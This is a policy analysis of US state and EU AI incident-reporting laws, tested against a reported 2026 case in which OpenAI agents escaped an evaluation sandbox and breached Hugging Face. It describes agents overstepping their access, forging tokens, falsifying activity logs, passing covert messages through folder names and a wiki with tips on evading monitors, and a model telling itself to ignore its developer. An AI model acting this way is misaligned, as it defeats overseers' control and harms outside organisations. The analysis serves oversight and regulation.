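Illinois's form must include the same four items, but the sentence in SB 315 that creates the developer's duty lists only the first three. A company could therefore argue that answering the fourth, about internal use, is optional in Illinois, although leaving it blank would attract attention.

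A developer could comply in a few lines. It might write that on 3 May a model controlling a laboratory robot ignored a command to stop, and the robot burned a technician. It would give the reason for reporting as loss of control causing bodily injury, and state that the incident involved internal use of the model. An official would learn that the company itself was running the model, which would be useful if they might otherwise have suspected a foreign saboteur. But the developer would not have to name the model, include its instructions or explain why it ignored the command.

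Developers do not have to fill these gaps in a later report. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", whereas signatories of the EU Code must send updates every four weeks and finish with a root cause analysis. The state laws also do not require developers to preserve the logs of an incident. New York's RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

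Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for California's reports, directs the public and developers to the same secure portal. The three states must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. This discretion matters for an intrusion because the victim often knows about it before the developer does.

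### Summaries of risk from internal use

The portal also accepts summaries of any assessments developers have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Large frontier developers must send these summaries to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule, even if no incident has occurred. New York and Illinois require the same.

In California the developer sets the alternative schedule and must only inform Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to it. A California developer could therefore decide that six months was reasonable, and Cal OES would have to show that it was not.

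These summaries can give a government background that an incident report lacks. If a summary showed that a developer had an unreleased model it considered capable of serious cyberattacks, investigators facing an unfamiliar intruder could contact that developer too. But the laws set no minimum content for a summary, so it need not name a model or describe what it can do. On a quarterly schedule, the latest summary could also be almost three months old when an attack begins.

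Developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. California and New York limit this loophole by requiring a safety framework that describes how the company assesses that risk. During 2027, Illinois will require the summaries but not the framework, though a developer also subject to California's law will still have to maintain one.

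### How New York narrowed its law

New York's legislature first passed a much broader reporting duty. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version, which required developers to report "safety incidents" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. The deadline was already 72 hours. A safety incident was either an actual catastrophe, which the bill called critical harm, or one of four other events if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

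- a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that repealed the original text and adopted California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the result as closer to California's law on some key definitions but markedly different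 from it elsewhere.

The biggest loss was reports of near misses. None of the four listed events required an injury, so a developer would have had to report stolen weights as soon as the theft gave evidence of a greater risk. Now it has to report the theft only if someone is hurt. Developers also no longer have to report failures of their controls unless those failures fit one of California's categories.

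The original list would also have helped with attribution. Developers would have had to explain why an event qualified, so they would often have had to tell the state whether a model had acted unasked or a person had used it without permission. This is close to the distinction between autonomous behaviour and misuse, which California's four categories draw less directly.

Hochul's objection had some merit. "Unauthorised use" could mean a stolen account or a customer breaking the terms of service, and companies might have disagreed about how much evidence counted as "demonstrable". But the replacement is hardly more precise, because deciding whether deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk" takes just as much judgement. The amendments made the duty easier to comply with mainly by covering fewer events.

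Some changes strengthened the law. The original applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Its casualty threshold for a critical harm was 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, compared with more than 50 in the final version. The final version also added the field for internal use and the periodic summaries.

### Penalties and federal substitutes

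In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty over a missed report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original bill set those limits at $10 million and $30 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum fine for a company of similar size is hundreds of times higher. The state fines are therefore unlikely to outweigh the commercial cost of admitting to a serious incident, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

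Each state also lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead. Under California's law, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates California law if it fails to do so.

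The federal standard need not require any report to California, so Cal OES could receive none. But in New York, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI, a developer that uses the federal route must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits, including audits of how the company reports incidents. Reports that go straight to a federal agency might even improve attribution.

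SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a company from disclosing anything about a model, the company could argue that it had no duty to report an incident involving that model to Cal OES.

### The state laws beside the EU duty

The EU requires reports on more kinds of harm than the three states do, but the states also cover one kind of event that involves no harm. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital and one patient died, the developer would ordinarily have to report the death in the EU. The developer probably would not have to report it in the three states, because nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user wanted and the death toll was far below the catastrophic threshold. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring and hurt no one, the states could require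 a report but the EU would not.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline, and what starts it | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any of the four critical safety incidents; all except deception require actual harm | 15 days from discovering the incident; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether linked to internal use |
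| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Same four items |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Date, reasons and description; the form also has a field for internal use |
| EU, Article 55 of the AI Act | A serious incident, in which one of four listed harms has happened | "Without undue delay"; under the voluntary Code, 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; under the Code, nine items, including the chain of events and, later, a root cause analysis |

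## Did the laws cover the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face?

The July 2026 breach is the best test so far of what these laws cover, because both companies published detailed technical accounts of it. California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty were already in force. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition, so the analysis of that definition applies to theirs too.

### How the breach unfolded

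OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents taking the test worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and got the software they needed through an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's answers and broke into its systems to get them. They used login credentials that were already exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

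The unreleased research prototype carried out most of the breach. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available commercially, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on a Hugging Face production machine and copied some rows from a private dataset. Across both models, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

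The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from the disclosure that Hugging Face published on 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents probe the package server, use it to leave each other messages and eventually reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the agents' message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
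| 5 July | After the package server fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13–15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose model was responsible. It says it has reported the matter to law enforcement agencies. |
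| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unexpected agent activity inside OpenAI's network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the table gives a range of dates. For five to seven days, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name, by 16 July, but they could not have learned the source from OpenAI before 20 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government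 authorities, but it gives no date.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July (the evening of 8 July in California), according to Hugging Face's timeline, which is excerpted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible about eleven days after that first action.

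The two companies solved the problem by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server, and the same outside storage account, in its own investigation. Hugging Face's evidence therefore pointed directly to OpenAI, but confirming what it meant took a conversation with OpenAI.

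OpenAI was also lucky to make the connection when it did. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that attack, the investigation that uncovered the credentials might have started later.

No reporting deadline could have shortened the week in which Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's role, because the deadlines start only once the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI published its role a day after discovering it, well within the deadlines of 15 days in California and five days under the EU Code.

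A duty to report the earlier failure might have helped more. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers. New York's original bill listed critical failures of a developer's controls among its reportable events. If OpenAI had accepted that this failure was evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe, a report would have been due by 8 July. An authority with that report would have had an obvious reason to call OpenAI when Hugging Face reported an unidentified AI intruder the following week.

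### Which part of SB 53 could apply

As the victim, Hugging Face was in a fairly ordinary legal position. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that a victim has the same duties to report a breach whether a person or an AI carried out the attack, while the attacking side's legal position is less clear.

SB 53 counts loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the breach, so it doesn't qualify under that category, though the category seems natural for agents that escaped a test and attacked another company. Nobody stole the models' weights, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The only category left is the fourth, in which a model deceives its own developer.

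KQED was not quite right when it reported in July that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's deception category requires no injury, and it excludes fewer evaluations than KQED's wording suggests.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the breach against each element of that category. It concludes that the breach might satisfy one or more elements, but it is far less clear that it satisfies all of them, as the law requires. The paper was written in July, before much of the evidence was public.

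### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the models had done this. The models had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions, which looks like deception. But they might have just been using every available means to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

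On 5 August, two OpenAI employees gave more details of the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI removed the agents' ability to post messages, the agents began creating folders and using the folder names as messages. This defeated a control, but it may not have been deceptive. The agents needed a way to communicate and could still use folder names, which anyone who listed the folders could have read.

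OpenAI's technical report, which MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) dates to 26 August, describes two better candidates, in which agents made something false look genuine. In June, an agent gave the package server a forged access token with an invalid signature, and the server mistakenly returned a valid one with administrator rights. In July, agents got the server to store their own software under the name of a trusted package.

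OpenAI could answer that the agents had fooled a computer program and not the company. If forging a credential counts as deceiving the developer, a great many intrusions would meet this element, and the word "deceptive" would barely narrow the law. But a developer's controls are largely computer programs, so a rule that covered only deception of human employees would leave out much of what "controls or monitoring" ordinarily means.

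Falsified records are stronger evidence that the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. People and monitoring tools rely on such logs to find out what an agent has done. It is unclear whether the false entries would have misled anyone or anything other than the program that scored the test. If not, the agents cheated but may not have subverted the monitoring.

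*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, however, Küsters's analysis for the European think tank cep, draws on the Black Hat presentation to argue that concealment was not the main problem. In some reasoning traces, the agents apparently acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, and OpenAI's difficulty was finding those traces among millions of others. But an agent can be candid in its reasoning and still falsify a log, and SB 53 does not require a model to be deceptive everywhere. The later evidence as a whole probably satisfies this element, mainly because of the logs.

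### Was the test designed to produce this behaviour?

SB 53 excludes cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym instead measured whether models could exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion because, as far as they knew, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

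A foreseeable side effect of a test is not what the test was designed to elicit. An attack on the test environment was foreseeable, because OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks by complex routes and had removed the classifiers that would normally block them. Someone could use this to defend the opposite reading. But if foreseeable side effects counted as what a test was designed to elicit, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by a capable hacking model, so long as it occurred during a hacking test.

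Some of the earlier conduct happened outside evaluations. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was working on a spreadsheet task that linked to files it could not open, so it attacked the package server to reach them. The exclusion cannot cover that episode, but the attempt failed and there is less evidence that it involved deception.

### Did the breach show a greater risk of catastrophe?

The deception must also occur in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. The breach caused little financial harm and no injuries, so they thought it was far from an event that kills dozens of people or causes a billion dollars of damage.

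The agents' restraint supports them. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services ran in a mode that only simulates the result. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the recovered actions failed. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and a model with such a narrow goal is quite different from one that would shut down a hospital.

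But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk concerns more than a model's goals. The causes it lists include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The breach involved both, but it remains uncertain how much harm such an attack could foreseeably cause.

The technical report gives reasons to think the scale could be large. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They did this days after OpenAI had found and shut down their earlier takeover of its server. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. If a developer cannot reliably remove its own agents from systems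 they have broken into, that is some evidence that the risk extends beyond one test.

OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the incident implied that its models' theoretical hacking capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". That is close to an admission that the breach demonstrated something about risk. It is still a matter of judgement whether the increase in risk was material and whether it concerned harm on the scale the law requires. The case for reporting is considerably stronger than it looked in July, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

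### What Cal OES told the legislature

Cal OES decided that the breach was not reportable. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a state hearing on privacy and consumer protection that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

Snow gave this answer 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, and before METR published its finding about the falsified logs. The answer was defensible on what was public at the time, because three of the four categories plainly did not apply and the evidence of deception was weak. The later disclosures weaken it, because whether the laws covered the breach now depends almost entirely on the element of catastrophic risk.

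The office's position had not visibly changed by September, when Mission Local published its article. A spokesperson said that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but incidents in which a company's own models escape its control and attack someone else are unusual enough that a state could require reports of them without also collecting reports of routine incidents such as stolen laptops.

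Snow's view does not bind the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation into the breach. But the testimony gives developers a reason not to report similar incidents. A company whose agents break into another firm without injuring anyone can now point out that the office that receives reports thought a very similar case did not meet the threshold for reporting.

The sequence also illustrates a circularity that Arnold and Llerena identified. To decide whether the breach was reportable, Cal OES needed to know what the agents had done to hide their activity and how dangerous they were, which are the facts an incident report should provide. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether companies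 have had no reportable incidents or have decided not to report them.

If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, counting from the discovery on 20 July. The report would have added little to the company's blog post. One addition would have been the date of the incident, which SB 53 requires. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had disclosed exactly when the attack took place.

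If the agents' earlier takeover of the package server was itself reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI was about to work out for itself that they were responsible.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's executives have also since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

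### Did the breach cause a harm that EU law covers?

The EU has no equivalent of California's deception clause, so the breach had to be reported there only if it led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure suffered an irreversible disruption. That leaves serious harm to property and infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy.

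There is a reasonable case for each. The agents copied private code and data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace its credentials. They also reached the company's internal messaging platform, where staff conversations may well have contained personal data. But the public accounts do not quantify the losses or establish that the agents exposed anyone's personal data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined, so an official and a company lawyer could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

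The EU's Code of Practice gives companies that follow it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI became aware of its models' probable involvement on 20 July, so the deadline under the Code would have been 25 July. That deadline would have been legally binding only if the breach also caused one of the four harms.

### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

The larger dispute is over Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues that the breach therefore "likely falls outside" the reporting rules, since the evaluation was internal, the model was unreleased, and the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. He adds that the gap is structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation authorities, by contrast, investigate accidents involving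 test flights as well as certified aircraft.

He treats the breach as the work of the unreleased prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part. Article 2(8) exempts activity before a model goes on the market, so it offers much less protection for tests on a model that customers already use.

OpenAI could argue that the version in the test was not the version it sold, because it ran without the usual classifiers and with weaker safeguards. But classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, so switching them off doesn't change the model itself. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had also retrained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less, because that would have produced different weights.

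*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The technical report shows how much reportability could depend on chance. If OpenAI had run only the prototype that week, no commercial model would have taken part, and Küsters's objection would have applied to the whole breach. Hugging Face would still have suffered much the same damage, because the prototype could have carried out the main attack without help. If OpenAI had stopped the agents at the edge of its own network, there might have been no serious harm to report, although the failure of its safeguards would have been almost as informative.

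If only an unreleased model is involved, the developer could try to claim the exemption in Article 2(8). That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents did act in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. That describes a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to test anything on Hugging Face. Read literally, the Act would deny the exemption to a developer that deliberately tested an agent on a company that had agreed to it, but a developer whose agent broke into a company without permission could still try to claim it.

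Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, rejects that result. He told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. In support, a lawyer could argue that the exemption covers a testing activity, and that this activity ended once the agents began stealing another company's data. But the agents were still working on their test questions when they stole it.

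Internal use might also bring a model within the Act's rules. The European Commission told MLex that such use, including tests like OpenAI's, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 of the Act lends this some support. It says that the duties on models should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can sometimes apply to other internal uses. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a prototype that only a small number of researchers used, but a company whose unreleased model writes the code for its products would find it harder to claim.

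Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers models that escape from testing. He has a good point, particularly about incident reporting, because a developer has days to decide whether it must report and cannot wait for the Commission to decide whether its model was on the market.

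### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI informed the EU despite the legal doubt. Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters from a briefing on 31 July, quoted a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. If the official was right, OpenAI must have told the Commission on one of those two days.

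The Commission has not published what OpenAI told it. The official said that both companies would provide more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". That sounds more like a briefing than a completed incident form. However, Article 55 does not prescribe a form, so an informal message with the relevant facts might have satisfied it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also records that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California's officials considered the breach below their threshold.

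The notification was quick, and in this case the EU learned the source of the attack at least as early as the public did. But the AI Office could not yet use the Act to demand anything more, because its enforcement powers would not take effect for about another twelve days. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received them.

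By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their summer incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the inquiry raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the latest developments.

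## What did governments learn of the other incidents of 2026, and from whom?

OpenAI told the European Commission about its part in the Hugging Face breach within about a day of discovering it. Governments heard about several other incidents of 2026 much later, and sometimes from people with no connection to the company responsible. The table compares the Hugging Face breach with five other cases. For the last three cases listed, it uses the date of disclosure as the latest possible date of the event.

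| Incident | When the developer knew | When a government learned | First source for a government | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board, spring | Weeks before September, perhaps by June | Disputed; the Commission reportedly had a report by 7 September | Unclear | 4 September, from outside researchers and the press |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry, May | By mid-September | By 18 September | Probably outside researchers | 11 September, from outside researchers |
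| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | 20 July | By 16 July (law enforcement); 20 or 21 July (Commission) | The victim, then OpenAI | 16 July, from the victim; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems during tests, by 30 July | By 30 July | Before the public did | Briefing by Anthropic | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta model enters another company's systems during a test, by August | By August | Not established | Not established | August, confirmed by Meta |
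| Google model enters three companies' systems, by September | By September | Not established | Not established | September, confirmed by Google |

According to Information Age, Australia's government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had permission to read the site but not to write to it. Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* reported that the agents found a web request that let them post anyway.

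For about two months, the agents used the wiki to share answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them, ways around sandbox restrictions, and tips on hiding from human monitors. Estimates of the number of posts range from about 15,000 to more than 18,000. In June the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were weak evidence, since anyone could have registered them, including someone who wanted to blame OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

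OpenAI did not say when it had found out. Reuters, which broke the story alongside the researchers, quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who had known for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not address the claim about executives.

The wiki's records suggest that someone at OpenAI may have known around June, even if the company's leaders learned only in August. The researchers found that visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses had looked at the site, and that the agents' posts stopped abruptly afterwards. They inferred that staff had discovered the activity and shut it down. That is plausible, but the posts may have stopped because the training run ended.

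If OpenAI staff visited the wiki in June, the company did detect the activity, and the failure came later, when someone had to decide whether it was reportable. Better monitoring would not fix that. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* described the failure as one of detection, on the grounds that outside researchers found the activity and OpenAI's monitoring did not.

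### Did OpenAI report the wiki to the EU?

On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about the wiki, according to The Next Web, which cited Reuters. He would not say when the report arrived.

Outsiders can learn very little from the confirmation without the filing date. If OpenAI filed the report in June, the EU's reporting duty gave the AI Office evidence almost three months before the public heard about the incident. If OpenAI filed it on 5 September, the AI Office probably learned of the incident from the news, and the report only added detail.

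There is also some doubt that OpenAI reported the wiki at all. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Euractiv and The Next Web seem to rely on the same remarks. The Next Web quotes Regnier as saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and Euractiv supports its claim with a link to its own article about that warning. Perhaps Regnier confirmed that the Commission had a report from OpenAI, and journalists understood it to concern different incidents.

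Fortune and Euronews also reported the confirmation, but the outlets were all covering one spokesperson's answer, so their reports count as a single confirmation. Euractiv wrote later, just after obtaining a separate statement from the Commission about another incident. But the refusal to date the report makes more sense if the question was about the wiki, since an official had already said in July that OpenAI informed the Commission of the Hugging Face breach before announcing it. The Commission could settle this by publishing the report's date and naming the incident.

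### A misalignment finding or a security incident?

OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. It had already published research on other examples of misalignment and regarded this as one more. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, following the usual procedure.

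The label matters because different people normally handle the two kinds of event. A security team preserves logs, looks for victims and checks legal deadlines. Researchers who find odd behaviour in a model try to understand it, and may publish months later or not at all.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted that there was a real difference between the Hugging Face breach, which had security consequences for another organisation, and the wiki incident, which had looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderators had to clean it up. The agents had also gained the ability to write to a site they were only supposed to read, and the site's owner would probably have called it an attack if a person had done that 15,000 times.

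OpenAI also said that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and other serious harm.

The reply only partly succeeds, as The Next Web acknowledged. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused measurable harm, and the agents stole nothing. The takeover of a nearly abandoned website might count as a cybersecurity breach, but it is hard to call it a serious one. The AI Act also requires a report only when an incident leads to one of four listed harms, so a company could comply with both the Act and the Code without mentioning the wiki.

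American law probably did not cover it either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events", and Mission Local reached the same conclusion about SB 53. The closest category in California's law is deception of the developer, since the agents exchanged advice on avoiding OpenAI's monitors. But the law would have required a report only if OpenAI also concluded that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and agents cheating on their tasks is weak evidence of that.

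OpenAI did have procedures for the events that the laws name. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. By May 2026, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control and refers to investigations of both "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents", the European and American legal terms. OpenAI's statement in September that it had no standard was therefore true only of misalignment that falls short of the legal definitions.

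### RubyGems

On 11 September, a week after the wiki story, independent security researchers said publicly that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

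A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the spokesperson did not say that. Euractiv also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. An attempted break-in that harmed nobody would not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, however worrying it was.

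A formal report would still have been useful, because the researchers and the company disagreed about what had happened. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had to set out the chain of events and describe the material showing its model's part in them. An official could then have compared that account with the researchers' evidence. Informal contact may have produced the same information, but the Code's list of nine items does not apply to phone calls or meetings.

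Outsiders could find both incidents because they took place on public websites that keep records. They would have had little chance of finding an agent that spent May inside a private company's network unless the company noticed and disclosed it. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was also unlikely to uncover earlier episodes, because OpenAI had limited METR and its fellow investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, as Mission Local reported, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

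### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The teams then put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described:

- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
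- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within twelve business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track will generally be for complex cases that involve third parties.

If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks a case should be published, the employee can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating, and it says it favours publication even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. Security and legal obligations can delay the details.

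The six cases show how much lower this threshold is than the legal one. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it uses to keep track of long tasks, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched the software-sharing site GitHub for access keys that people had exposed by mistake, and made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. In a third, agents working together were told to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could fetch it.

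None of these cases appears to have injured anyone, disrupted infrastructure or caused serious damage. The EU would therefore have had little basis to demand a report, and California could have demanded one only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The voluntary list already gives regulators better evidence of which safeguards fail than anything SB 53 is known to have produced.

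The framework would be less helpful to an agency investigating a live attack. Six business days is at least eight calendar days, compared with five days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach. The slowest track also covers cases involving third parties, which a government is most likely to be investigating. The wiki, RubyGems and the Hugging Face breach would probably all have been on that track. Under the framework, OpenAI tells the public, so a government without another channel to the company would find out at the same time as everyone else.

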